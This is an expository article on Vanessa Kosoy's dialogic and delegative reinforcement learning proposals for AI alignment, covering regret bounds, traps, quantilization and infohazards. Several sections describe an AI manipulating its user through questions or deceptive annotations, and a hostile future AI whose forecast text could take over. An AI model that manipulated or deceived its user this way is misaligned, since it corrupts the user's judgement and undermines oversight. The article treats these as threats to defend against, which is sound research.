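# Vanessa Kosoy's dialogic reinforcement learning proposal

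## Regret bounds, traps and delegative reinforcement learning

Dialogic reinforcement learning is a proposed way to make an AI system pursue what its user actually wants, a problem known as AI alignment. Vanessa Kosoy sketched it in 2019 in short posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The AI learns what its user believes and values by asking questions in a formal language, each with an explanation in natural language. It should end up doing nearly as well as the user's own knowledge allows.

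"Nearly as well" has a precise meaning here, taken from reinforcement learning theory. Kosoy works independently, according to Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Since 2017, Kosoy had been proving theorems in this theory about a simpler arrangement, delegative reinforcement learning, in which the AI asks no questions but can hand a decision to a human.

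### Regret and the long term

In each round, a reinforcement learner picks an action, observes the state of the world and collects a reward between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward n rounds ahead counts γⁿ times as much as one now. Multiplying the weighted sum by 1−γ gives a score that also lies between 0 and 1. The score depends mainly on the next 1/(1−γ) rounds, which is about 100 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the learner plans over an ever longer term, and any single wasted round becomes negligible because it is worth only about 1−γ of the score. In the limit, only mistakes that keep lowering rewards indefinitely still matter.

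The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about which world it is in, each fully describing how actions change the state, and a prior that gives each hypothesis a probability. It updates these probabilities from observations using Bayes' rule. The learner's regret is how far its expected score falls below that of the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for the true world. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret, and a good one goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

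Such proofs usually rely on realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses on the list is exactly true. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), points out that this assumption can't hold for any AI in the real world, if only because the world contains the computer that runs the AI. Kosoy later worked on infra-Bayesianism, which aims to avoid the assumption by using hypotheses that only partly describe the world.

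In the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's wider programme, bounds of this sort serve as a safety criterion. Byrnes describes the programme as first finding conditions that would make a powerful AI safe, then looking for algorithms that provably meet them. If the score measures the right thing, a guarantee of performance is also a guarantee of safety. Kosoy makes as many simplifying assumptions as possible without losing the problem's core difficulty, solves that case, and then weakens the assumptions. Byrnes doubts that powerful AI systems will be anything like Bayesian reasoners. Kosoy replies that the claim is about how well they perform, regardless of their internal workings, and that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior.

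### Why traps defeat ordinary bounds

Suppose a machine has two levers that look alike. One starts the machine, which then gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other permanently breaks it, so the reward is always 0. An agent that pulls neither lever also gets no reward.

An agent that knew which lever was good would pull it at once and score 1. An agent that doesn't know sees the same thing until its first pull whichever lever is good, so in both cases it pulls left first with the same probability p and right first with the same probability q. Its score is at most p if the left lever is good and at most q if the right one is. Since p + q cannot exceed 1, its average score over the two cases is at most one half, and its average regret is at least one half. This holds for every γ, and waiting does not help because the agent learns nothing until it pulls a lever.

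*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) uses a simpler example, with two actions and no option to wait, and defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to the planning horizon. Most earlier theory avoided the problem either by assuming that the environment had no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Episodic approaches either reset the world after each episode or evaluated each episode only from the state the agent had already reached, which ignores the lasting harm from earlier mistakes. Algorithms with good episodic guarantees over broad classes of environments explore at random, and Kosoy notes that they eventually enter every trap they encounter. This may be tolerable in a simulator, but not when controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery if no simulation is accurate enough.

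Suppose the agent now has an advisor who knows which lever is which. The advisor need not be efficient, so suppose it never touches the fatal lever, pulls the good one with probability 0.1 each round, and otherwise does nothing. If the agent hands over control until the advisor first pulls a lever, it loses about nine rounds of reward on average. At γ = 0.999, its regret is about 0.009 instead of at least 0.5, and this regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

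### The delegative setting

Delegative reinforcement learning generalises this. In each round the agent either acts directly or delegates to the advisor, who chooses from the same actions. When it delegates, the agent sees both the advisor's choice and the result. Kosoy presented the paper at a workshop on safe machine learning at the ICLR conference, as MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced. The paper's theorem covers finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

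Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", which means that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value and, in every state, has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. Such an advisor must be very cautious but needs little skill. Where every action is harmless, even an advisor who picks at random can qualify. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor could lose a fixed share of the attainable reward forever, so the agent has to learn when to stop delegating.

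The algorithm begins with N hypotheses, all equally probable, each describing both the world and the advisor's habits. At regular intervals the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the next draw. Before each action it runs a check. If under any surviving hypothesis the advisor would never take that action in that state, the agent delegates. After each round it updates its beliefs, and it strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has dropped below a threshold η. (If the hypothesis it is following gets struck off midway, the agent takes any action that passes the check, and delegates if none does.)

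In the lever example, an agent that samples the hypothesis "left is good" would choose to pull left. But a sane advisor would never pull left if the rival hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates. The advisor's first pull then shows which hypothesis is true.

The method is safe because, as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the agent takes only actions by itself that the real advisor might have taken, and the real advisor does not enter traps. The remaining danger is that the agent removes the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most of order ηN. Delegation stays rare because the agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do. Watching the advisor then helps it tell them apart, and with only N hypotheses the total information to gain is limited. A lower η makes the agent safer but also makes it delegate more often.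 Kosoy lets η fall slowly as the horizon grows, so agents with longer horizons are more cautious.

The check requires the agent to be confident that the advisor could take the action in that state. The agent can generalise to that from other states, which is why the bound grows with the number of hypotheses and not the number of states. Byrnes at first described the check as "only do what you have seen the human do", and a commenter under the 2019 post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* asked whether this was so. Kosoy corrected both.

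### What the theorem guarantees

For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that whichever of the N hypotheses is true,

regret ≤ C · [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1) · (1 − γ) ]^(1/4)

Here |A| is the number of actions and C is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. The quantity t̄ measures how damaging a recoverable mistake can be, averaged over the hypotheses. It relates to mixing time, which is how long the world takes to settle into its long-run pattern when the agent acts optimally. If the world settles slowly, recovering from a mistake also takes longer.

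Because of the fourth root, the upper bound on regret falls slowly as the horizon grows. A horizon 10,000 times longer lowers the bound by a factor of ten, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The advisor's skill matters surprisingly little, since an advisor that takes optimal actions one-sixteenth as often at most doubles the bound. The number of hypotheses, N, matters much more because it enters the bound with the power 3/2.

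For example, with 100 hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 10 and C assumed to be 1, the formula gives a regret bound below 1 only once the horizon passes about 10¹⁵ rounds. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at shorter horizons. The algorithm may do far better than the bound, as the lever example suggests. The theorem is valuable because it shows that a learner can avoid traps and still approach the optimum, but it doesn't estimate how well a real system would perform.

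It also needs realizability for both the world and the advisor, because the true hypothesis must describe both correctly. One must fix γ in advance, since the algorithm's settings depend on it.

### The objection about lasting traps

The 2019 theorem refines one in Kosoy (2017), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which obtained the same fourth-root rate but did not work out how it depends on N, ε and mixing time. The 2017 essay also allows for corrupt states, in which the advisor and the reward signal both become unreliable, provided that the advisor never leads the agent into one.

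Michael Cohen objected in a comment that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, those in which the agent can always get back to where it was. If so, it would not cover lasting traps, the problem it was meant to address. Cohen had searched the essay for "ergodic" without finding it, and pointed to a line in a proof where Kosoy assumes that all states are reachable from the starting state. Cohen wrote that if the unreachable states are discarded, "You could just be left with one state after that!" Kosoy did not reply there.

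Cohen's objection, as stated, looks mistaken. The assumption requires that the agent can reach every state from the start, but not that it can get back, which ergodicity would also require. It therefore allows a state such as a wrecked machine, which the agent can reach but not return from. Excluding states that the agent can never reach also loses no generality.

A stronger version of the worry concerns environments outside finite Markov decision processes. In the discussion under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy granted that going beyond these, or beyond environments with enough ergodicity, causes problems. Kosoy suggested assuming that, apart from catastrophes, the advisor never strays so far from the best course that returning to it would take too long. A commenter answered that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy thought it could hold approximately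 because most superficially reasonable actions have no irreversible consequences of great importance, but this is an empirical claim that no theorem addresses.

In the 2017 essay, Kosoy also acknowledged that the approach requires an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. Kosoy called this requirement unrealistic for humans and unsuitable for modelling an AI whose job is to prevent catastrophes. The case Kosoy had in mind was stopping someone else's dangerous AI, which a human advisor cannot demonstrate how to do. Kosoy's later extension therefore allows the advisor's policy a small probability of disaster.

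### When only the advisor sees the reward

So far the agent has observed its own rewards, which assumes that someone has already specified what the user wants. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) removes that assumption. Only the advisor knows the environment and the reward. Kosoy proves that a Bayesian agent still attains nearly all the available value in the long-term limit if the truth is among its countably many hypotheses. The result holds in general environments, not just Markov decision processes.

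In return, the advisor must be much more capable, and its chance of choosing an action must fall steeply as the loss from that action grows. Kosoy's toy example has three actions: one leads into a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. The advisor's probability of entering the trap must shrink faster than exponentially in t^(2/3), where t is the planning horizon. But the advisor need only slightly prefer the action that earns 1 to the one that earns 0, so on its own it might score little more than one half. The agent delegates for on the order of t^(2/3) rounds, then always takes the action the advisor picked most often, and its score approaches 1 as t grows.

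Kosoy acknowledges that it is still unrealistic to assume the advisor knows the environment. If the same action is fatal in one world and indispensable in another, and nothing distinguishes the worlds beforehand, no method can guarantee success in both. Any guarantee is therefore limited by what humans know. Kosoy offers a weaker guarantee for an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as calibrated, the agent converges to what is optimal according to them. Kosoy describes the need as "a way to transmit the designer's knowledge to the AI" without building an elaborate prior by hand.

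Delegation conveys only part of that knowledge, because the advisor shows actions and never states beliefs or values. Suppose the advisor always leaves the right lever alone. The advisor may believe that it wrecks the machine, or may know that it is harmless but not want what it produces. The agent sees the same behaviour in either case, and the difference matters as soon as the machine changes. The advisor also reveals nothing about situations that never come up, or about outcomes the advisor would welcome but does not know how to bring about. Kosoy's dialogic scheme has the same target, the best that the human's own knowledge allows, which Kosoy calls a subjective regret bound. But in that scheme the AI can ask the user directly what the right lever does and whether the user wants what it produces.

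## How the 2019 question-and-answer protocol works

In the first of the 2019 posts, Kosoy called dialogic reinforcement learning the most promising alignment scheme she knew of at the time. She began by defining success and then described a way for the AI and the user to talk.

### The subjective regret bound

Kosoy's criterion measures regret against the user's own picture of the world instead of the true world. That picture gives a probability to each way the world might work, and it includes how much the user would value the results. Every policy π then has a value V(π), which is the score it would get on average if the user's beliefs were right. The AI's subjective regret is

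(highest V(π) of any policy) − V(the AI's policy)

and a subjective regret bound requires this gap to go to zero as γ approaches 1. Kosoy takes this as the main formal criterion of alignment, and possibly the only one.

In the earlier example of the machine with two levers, if the user is 90% sure that the left lever is the good one, the best policy given those beliefs is to pull left, which has a value of 0.9. Picking a lever at random has a value of 0.5, so an AI that does this has a subjective regret of 0.4. Asking the user first takes one round, which lowers the value by about 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

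The user may be wrong. If the left lever is the fatal one, the AI wrecks the machine, but its subjective regret is still close to zero because it took the best action given the user's beliefs.

The criterion still allows the AI to depart from the user's first guess. If the user believes that opening a hatch would reveal which lever is which, the best policy given those beliefs opens the hatch first and has a value close to 1. An AI that meets the bound can therefore end up knowing much more than the user, as long as the user's initial beliefs allow it to interpret what it finds.

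### A language for beliefs and values

The AI doesn't know the user's beliefs at the start, so it has to ask about them in a highly expressive formal language, F. Statements in F are about a model of the world as the AI encounters it, which includes the AI's observations and actions, the rewards, and corruption. Kosoy uses "corruption" to mean anything that manipulates the user or makes the user's answers unreliable.

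Kosoy leaves open what form the user's values take. The simplest option is a reward that the AI perceives directly, like points in a game, but people also care about things the AI can't see. Kosoy had already derived a regret bound for one such case in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). In that case, the agent never perceives the reward but can estimate it at any moment through an experiment, which may have downsides. The user's values could also include preferences that conflict from one time to the next, or be so uncertain that the user can't put probabilities on them.

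The model also includes the dialogue itself and the user's behaviour in it, so the AI can ask how likely the user is to still answer reliably after, say, ten hours of conversation. The user's answer to that question may itself be unreliable, so the AI can't establish the user's reliability just by asking. The scheme therefore has to assume from the outset that most questions are fairly safe to ask.

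### One question from start to finish

If a user never touches the right lever, the agent could not tell from watching whether the user fears wrecking the machine or just doesn't want what it produces, but it can find out by asking two questions.

A question in F can ask for the probability of a statement or for the expected value of a quantity. The first question might be

P( output(t) = 0 for every t > now | pull the right lever now )

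This formula is short, but questions about important features of the world would be very complex, and Kosoy considers it infeasible to expect users to understand them without help. So the AI attaches an annotation in natural language, such as "If I pull the right lever now, how likely is it that the machine never produces anything again?" The annotation has to explain the question and convince the user that it translates the formula accurately.

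The user judges the annotation before answering, and can accept it, reject it or grade it. Perhaps the user objects that the machine also gives off heat, and asks whether that counts as producing something. The AI tries again with "never produces another finished part". The user accepts this and answers 5%, so fear of wrecking the machine is probably not the reason. In its second question, the AI asks for an expected value, namely how good the user would find the parts made with the right lever pulled, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer of 0.1 indicates that the user just doesn't want those parts.

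The AI and the user now share a concept that they might call a "dead" machine. The AI can use it in later questions, such as how likely it is that a mechanic could revive a dead machine within a week. They can then use "dead" to explain "repairable", and "repairable" to explain further concepts. Kosoy describes this as building a new shared language in which each generation of concepts relies on the previous one. The shared language makes long questions manageable, but a misunderstanding about "dead" would carry over into every concept built on it.

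The user can also define a concept by example, perhaps by sorting photographs of machines into dead and working ones. The AI then has to generalise, and Kosoy would limit it to a fairly restricted family of rules that excludes "subagents", because a flexible enough rule could itself be a program with aims of its own, which sorts all the examples correctly and misbehaves later.

A user who can't read the formula has to rely on annotations the AI wrote to judge the translation. Kosoy sees strong connections between this problem and transparency research, which tries to help people understand how AI systems work.

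### Dangerous questions

Some questions could manipulate whoever reads them. An AI that searched hard for the question with the best expected result might well find one, since a manipulated user could give whatever answers the AI rates most highly.

Kosoy's defence is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015. The AI starts from a distribution of options that is reasonably safe to draw from. It ranks the options by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction φ, instead of taking the best one. For actions, MIRI suggests weighting each one by how likely a human would be to take it.

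Drawing from the top 1% makes no option more than 100 times as likely as in the original distribution. So if a draw from the original distribution is malicious with probability ε, a draw from the top fraction φ is malicious with probability at most ε/φ. Kosoy stated this bound in a later discussion of a related scheme. If one question in a million is malicious and the AI draws from the top 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000, even if every malicious question ranks near the top. Drawing from a smaller fraction raises the maximum risk, which reaches one in 100 for the top 0.01%. For the top millionth, the bound gives no protection.

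The AI therefore needs a fraction φ that is small enough to pick out useful questions but far larger than ε. Kosoy's key assumption is that such a fraction exists, because producing a useful question takes much less optimization than producing a malicious one. If one question in 100 is useful, the top 1% is small enough, but no choice of φ is both safe and effective if useful questions are as rare as malicious ones.

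Whether the assumption holds depends heavily on the original distribution. Almost any random string of formal symbols would be useless as a question, so the distribution must already favour sensible questions, but Kosoy doesn't specify how. MIRI gives the same warning about quantilization in general.

The bound also covers only a single question. If each question independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is nearly 10% after 1,000 questions and about 63% after 10,000. Taylor had already shown that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

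Kosoy extended the method to sequences of decisions in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, where the unknown penalty applies to the reward rather than to a single choice. The paper gives an algorithm that finds the right policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing over many steps is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. In the dialogic scheme, the AI should also learn what corrupts the user and steer further away from it, which would lower the risk of each new question. The total risk then depends on how quickly the AI learns, and Kosoy gives no rate.

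### Misleading annotations and physical actions

A harmless formula can come with a deceptive annotation. Suppose the formula about the lever covered only the next 100 rounds, but the annotation used the word "never". Kosoy would have the AI write a second text that tries to refute the annotation. This idea comes from debate, an approach in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In a good refutation, the AI would point out the 100-round limit, and the user could reject the annotation without reading the formula.

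Kosoy suggests that a Bayesian framework might justify this by treating every argument as evidence and a biased argument as selective evidence. Debate would then help by supplying the evidence that the annotation left out. But the user still has to tell a sound refutation from one that only seems sound, and Kosoy's post doesn't argue that users can.

The AI also acts on the physical world, where it could fall into traps. Delegative reinforcement learning relied on an advisor to deal with this, whereas the dialogic scheme starts the AI with a baseline policy, a default such as doing nothing or imitating a human. The right baseline depends on the situation, since doing nothing would be unsafe at the controls of an aircraft. As the AI learns from the user's answers and its own observations, it begins to depart from the baseline where it has grounds to think this is safe.

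The AI can't stay cautious forever and still meet the regret bound. It can learn some facts most efficiently by asking the user, but the user doesn't know others, and the AI can discover those only by trying things out. Kosoy requires the algorithm to find the best combination of asking and experimenting, but doesn't give an algorithm that does this.

### When the user's answers fall short

Kosoy wants to assume as little as possible about the user's competence, so the scheme has to work even when users refuse to answer, change their minds or contradict themselves.

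A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail without being able to explain how they can tell. No question will extract that knowledge, so an AI that knows only the mechanic's answers may do worse than one that knew everything the mechanic does. Kosoy's first option is to assume that the questions the user can answer are enough. The second, which requires less of the user, is to weaken the bound by comparing the AI with an agent that knows every answer obtainable from the user.

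Contradictions are easier to deal with. If the user gives a 90% chance that the machine will be dead tomorrow and a 30% chance that it will be working, the AI explains that the figures can't both be right and asks the user to resolve the conflict. The AI can also save the user time by predicting some answers instead of asking for them, but only if the user's knowledge follows patterns regular enough to learn.

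When the user's answer changes, the AI believes the later answer over the earlier one. This is not enough if the AI has already done something irreversible based on the earlier answer, so Kosoy adds a commitment mechanism. Suppose the machine drives a pump in a flooding building. Pulling the right-hand lever would double the flow but might burn out the pump, and the AI has two hours before it must choose. Because the user may change their mind in that time, the AI waits until shortly before the deadline to ask for a committed answer.

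With that request, the AI describes the Pareto frontier, the options where improving one outcome would worsen another. One option might save the ground floor with a 30% chance of losing the pump, while another protects the pump and gives up the ground floor. The user sees what each answer would sacrifice and can think for as long as the rising water allows.

Even a committed answer isn't final. If the user takes it back after the pump has burnt out, the AI can no longer achieve the best overall result. Kosoy asks instead for what game theorists call subgame perfection, which here means that the AI recovers as well as possible from wherever it now stands. (Kosoy's later treatment of users who change their minds does without a separate commitment mechanism.)

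### Questions from the user

The user can question the AI too, which helps the user give better answers and keep track of the AI's plans. The AI translates the user's question from natural language into F, adding a justification of the translation and an attempted refutation. Quantilization applies here as well. The user can reject the translation and have the AI try again. Once the user accepts a translation, the AI gives the best answer it can produce. Some questions may call for a formal proof, which the AI may fail to find.

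The AI's answers can themselves be dangerous. Suppose the user asks what next year's most persuasive political pamphlet will look like. An accurate, detailed answer would contain the pamphlet and could sway the user just as the real one would. Kosoy calls such material an infohazard, here meaning information that is itself a source of corruption. An honest description of a possible future can be an infohazard even if the AI doesn't intend to manipulate the user.

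Kosoy offers two remedies. Designers could limit the channel to small amounts of data, so that the user might learn the pamphlet's likely effect on the vote but never read it. This is crude and rules out many harmless and useful answers. Or they could shape the AI's prior so that the AI recognises the danger by itself. It could then refuse or give a censored answer, and tell the user why. This keeps the channel more useful, but the prior must contain a good account of what corrupts people before the AI has had much chance to learn it.

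### Letting the AI out-compute the user

An AI that does only what is best given the user's knowledge might seem unable to reason beyond the user's own ability. People can't work through very detailed models of the world in their heads, so their beliefs might not contain such models.

Kosoy's answer is Turing reinforcement learning, an idea from an earlier discussion. It gives the learner a computer on which to run any program for a limited time. The learner's hypotheses can then describe part of the world by referring to a program, for instance "the river behaves as this simulation predicts". The user can believe such a statement without being able to run the simulation, and the AI can run it and act on the output.

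The AI can also prepare by computing in advance. Suppose it needs river forecasts within the hour, but the river simulation is a short program that takes a day to run. A much longer program gives the same output in a minute. Because complex hypotheses start with low prior probabilities, the AI would need an enormous number of river measurements to learn directly that the long program is right, but only a modest number to learn that the short one is. In its spare time, it can run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree. It can then use the long program to make fast forecasts without the extra measurements.

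Kosoy hoped to turn this into a theorem in which the amount of physical data needed depends only on the complexity of the physical hypothesis, and the amount of computation needed depends only on the complexity of the mathematical hypothesis. Kosoy called the idea "rather half-baked" when first presenting it and had not worked out the details. The idea would remove the limit on the user's computing power, but the user would still have to hold beliefs that point to the right computations. If the user trusts a bad simulation, the AI will start from that mistake.

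### The objection that the design has too many parts

A commenter on the post complained, "This design is made of so many parts!" and suggested proving that it is the universal answer to some formal question, which might look simpler. Kosoy was unsure this was possible, because alignment touches many aspects of the world. Deriving the design from very simple assumptions might require a theory that explains human civilisation and its evolution, at least in the abstract. Kosoy did trace the parts to more basic assumptions, most of them about the user.

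| Part of the design | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | The user is an agent that uses language |
| Quantilization, debate and censoring of infohazards | A small fraction of possible inputs can manipulate the user |
| Handling of incoherent answers, and the commitment mechanism | The user has limited access to their own beliefs and values |
| Translation between formal and natural language | The AI doesn't know in advance how these agents communicate |
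| Baseline policy, and again quantilization | The surrounding world is not entirely secure |

This shows that the parts are not arbitrary, since dropping one would mean denying something that seems true of people or of the world. But the commenter had asked for a proof that these parts are the right response to the assumptions and work together. Kosoy had no such proof and described reducing everything to a simple core as "a challenging research programme".

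Kosoy suggested how one might explain some of the assumptions. A theory of how several learning agents come to communicate might give a formal account of natural language. The proposal needs a baseline policy because it assumes a world that is stable in the short term but dangerous in the long term. Kosoy thought one could perhaps show that any world looks like this after agents have lived in it for a long time.

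The most fundamental assumption is about language. Kosoy pictures language users as nodes in a distributed AI system, each with its own objectives. Kosoy considers it an open philosophical question whether learning someone's values requires this assumption, but found it plausible that only agents that use language have truly well-defined values, or at least values defined well enough to extrapolate beyond the course the agent would follow on its own. If so, there may be no fact about what an animal without language would want in circumstances it would never reach by itself, even if someone could predict its behaviour perfectly.

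## Changing beliefs, and safety when the AI's model of the user is wrong

The subjective regret bound works only if the user has a single set of beliefs. A Bayesian user does, because every later opinion follows from the initial prior and the evidence since. Real people also change their minds because they are tired or have heard a good speech, or for no identifiable reason. No single prior then accounts for all their answers, so the original criterion is undefined.

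Kosoy considered such "fickle" users one of the central challenges for the scheme. In follow-up posts, Kosoy first extended the criterion to users whose beliefs change, then added a second criterion to limit the harm an AI can do when it can't model its user.

### A separate player for each moment

A person may plan in the evening to get up at six but prefer to sleep in the morning. Economists call such preferences dynamically inconsistent, and one way to analyse them is to treat the evening self and the morning self as two players in a game. Kosoy had already applied this idea to value learning by giving the user a different reward function in every state of the world. The follow-up posts extend the idea to beliefs.

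Every possible history of the AI's actions and observations now counts as a separate player. Each player makes one move, the AI's next action after that history. The player's payoff is the expected utility of the AI's policy, calculated with the user's beliefs and reward function at that point. A policy is an equilibrium if no player could raise its payoff by changing its move.

Regret becomes a sum of Bellman errors. The Bellman error of an action is

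(value of the best action now) − (value of the action taken)

where both values assume that the AI follows the equilibrium policy from the next step on. Kosoy adds up the errors only over histories that actually occur, so an AI that follows the equilibrium has zero regret.

In the flooding building example, the user thinks at noon that the water is equally likely to keep rising or to stop. Doubling the pump's flow is worth 0.9 if the water keeps rising and 0.3 if it stops, an average of 0.6. Protecting the pump is worth 0.5 either way. If the user expects to know by two o'clock whether the water will keep rising, waiting is worth (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, so doubling the flow at noon has a Bellman error of 0.1.

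But suppose the user expects to be exhausted by two o'clock and to pick an option more or less at random. Waiting is then worth only (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, so it has an error of 0.05. If the AI waits anyway, the exhausted user's beliefs determine the error of its choice at two o'clock. If that user rates protecting the pump at 0.7 and doubling the flow at 0.2, doubling the flow adds an error of 0.5.

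The new regret equals the old subjective regret if the user either updates by Bayes' rule on what the AI observes or never updates. The AI doesn't know at the start what kind of user it has, so it begins with a prior over possible worlds and users, which Kosoy calls an "ur-prior". Its expected regret is an average over these worlds and users.

Equilibrium may look like a poor standard, because players can settle into a bad one. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working but stays up late every night because he doesn't trust himself to make use of the next day if he goes to bed early. The essay also constructs an agent whose successive selves all want the same thing but still do badly, because each expects later selves to punish any change of course forever.

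Kosoy had noted that this doesn't happen when all the players share the same goals, since the equilibrium condition then guarantees the best overall result. The two claims are compatible if the condition applies to every history, including those that never occur. The successors in the essay's example would have no reason to carry out their punishment, as the essay points out. Users whose goals change are a harder case, because the game may then have several equilibria with different values, and Kosoy's definition doesn't specify which one the AI should match.

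### Learning about one's values and having them changed

The user may be unsure of their own current reward function. Someone who wonders whether they would enjoy living by the sea can rent a seaside cottage for a month and find that they hate it. They now know more about their reward function, but it hasn't changed. Their beliefs before the trip already implied that they would be likely to make a better decision after it, so the AI has a reason to help arrange it.

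Suppose a skilled campaigner makes the same person want whatever the campaigner is promoting. The later player has a different reward function and will pursue things the earlier player considers worthless, so the equilibrium policy acts to prevent the change before it happens. Kosoy calls the first kind of change "legitimate" and the second "illegitimate", and the criterion separates them without a list of forbidden influences.

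This protection applies only before the reward function changes. If the campaigner succeeds, the AI's later actions are scored by the new reward function, and the criterion gives the AI no reason to restore the old one.

The criterion also depends on what the user can foresee. An AI that gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument in moral philosophy could answer every question honestly and as clearly as possible, and still convince the user of something false. The user would experience this as learning. If the earlier user also expected such conversations to improve their judgement, the criterion would not count those conversations as harmful.

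### Commitment and attacks from the future

The revised criterion makes the 2019 protocol's commitment mechanism unnecessary, because the AI can decide whether to wait for the user's later beliefs based on how good the user currently expects them to be, as in the pump example. Sometimes the AI can predict the later beliefs instead of waiting.

Kosoy also thinks the criterion resists what she calls attacks from the future. Some alignment schemes have an AI forecast what a person would write after working on a problem for a long time. In some of the futures the forecaster considers, a hostile AI has taken over and writes the text instead. An accurate forecast would then reproduce the hostile AI's message in the present, where it could help create that AI.

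Designers can break this circle by forecasting a world in which nobody ever reads the forecast, but a hostile AI could still arise there for unrelated reasons. They can also shorten the forecast period by building long reasoning from many short steps. Some risk remains even then, because a competing project could produce a hostile AI at any moment once the technology is advanced enough.

An AI under the revised criterion may also forecast the user's later beliefs, but it gives them only as much weight as the present user would. If the user knows that a hostile AI might one day write their answers, they will not trust answers from such a future, so the AI won't either. This protects the user only if they have thought of that possibility.

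### How the AI interprets the user's beliefs about its choices

To calculate a Bellman error, the AI needs to know what the user thinks would happen if it acted differently. Kosoy's method uses infra-Bayesianism, the theory of incomplete models that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An incomplete model specifies only part of this, for example that a coin lands heads half the time, and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set, as if an adversary, whom Kosoy calls Murphy, had chosen the distribution.

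The user may think of the choice as one between programs to install, believing, for example, that "if I install an AI that always pays its debts, suppliers will give it credit." This belief predicts events from the AI's whole policy, but the AI has to choose one action at a time. In Kosoy's translation, Murphy first guesses the AI's policy, and the world then behaves as the user would expect under that policy. If the AI departs from the guess, it enters "Nirvana", an eternal state of maximal reward. Murphy tries to minimise the AI's reward and so avoids any guess that the AI's behaviour would refute. Each policy therefore has the value the user would expect from installing it. An AI that acts at random needs a more complicated version with statistical tests. One commenter found Nirvana distasteful, like a proof by contradiction, and thought that almost everything worth doing could be done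 more naturally without it. Kosoy was also unsure about it, but thought it "doesn't seem that bad" and was interested in any solution that avoided it.

### When the user is too complex to model

Kosoy soon found a serious fault in the revised criterion. Its regret bound assumes realizability, so it guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model. Incomplete models might capture some regularities in those beliefs, but perhaps not enough.

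Kosoy describes the criterion as "not robust to scaling down". A very capable AI could model the user well enough to be safe, and a very weak one couldn't do much damage. An AI of intermediate capability might be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but unable to tell that it shouldn't.

Kosoy therefore added a second criterion that must hold alongside the first. The AI must not fail catastrophically in any world that satisfies the scheme's basic assumptions, for instance that the baseline policy and most questions are fairly safe and that people's beliefs don't change too fast. The criterion allows that the AI may never learn to do well in some of these worlds, because it can't approach the best possible result in all of them.

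### Measuring dangerousness

To make "not fail catastrophically" precise, Kosoy picks some event S that the AI can observe and compares two policies. One follows the baseline until S happens and then switches to the subjectively optimal policy, which is the best one by the user's beliefs and values. The other follows the learning algorithm until S and then makes the same switch. The S-dangerousness of the algorithm is

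(expected utility of baseline until S, then optimal) − (expected utility of learning algorithm until S, then optimal)

If this is zero or negative, running the algorithm until S is no worse than following the baseline until S.

Suppose a machine contains an irreplaceable catalyst. The baseline policy is to leave it alone, which yields 0.2 points per round. The subjectively optimal policy would yield 1 point per round, but the learning algorithm hasn't found it. In the first round, the AI throws the catalyst away, and from then on the machine yields 0.3 points per round whatever anyone does.

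Over 100 rounds, ignoring discounting, the baseline earns 20 points and the learning algorithm 30. On this comparison the algorithm looks safe. Now let S be the arrival of a better AI after round 20. The two policies earn

baseline until S, then optimal: 20 × 0.2 + 80 × 1 = 84

learning algorithm until S, then optimal: 20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.3 = 30

so the S-dangerousness is 54. Kosoy includes S for this reason. Without it, the criterion would allow an AI that does no harm in the present but permanently destroys opportunities that a better AI could have used later. A safe algorithm needs low dangerousness for every S, since nobody knows in advance when the better AI will arrive.

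The dangerousness also equals a sum of Bellman errors over the rounds before S, measured against the value of the baseline-then-optimal policy. In the example, the whole 54 comes from the first round. This form also works for a fickle user, because each term can use the user's beliefs and values in that round.

A commenter thought the idea was close to attainable utility preservation (AUP), and perhaps identical. AUP penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, and throwing away the catalyst would probably incur that penalty. Kosoy saw some similarity but replied that AUP is a particular way to modify Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas the dangerousness bound is a condition that any algorithm either meets or fails. The condition requires only that running the AI should not make things worse than not running it.

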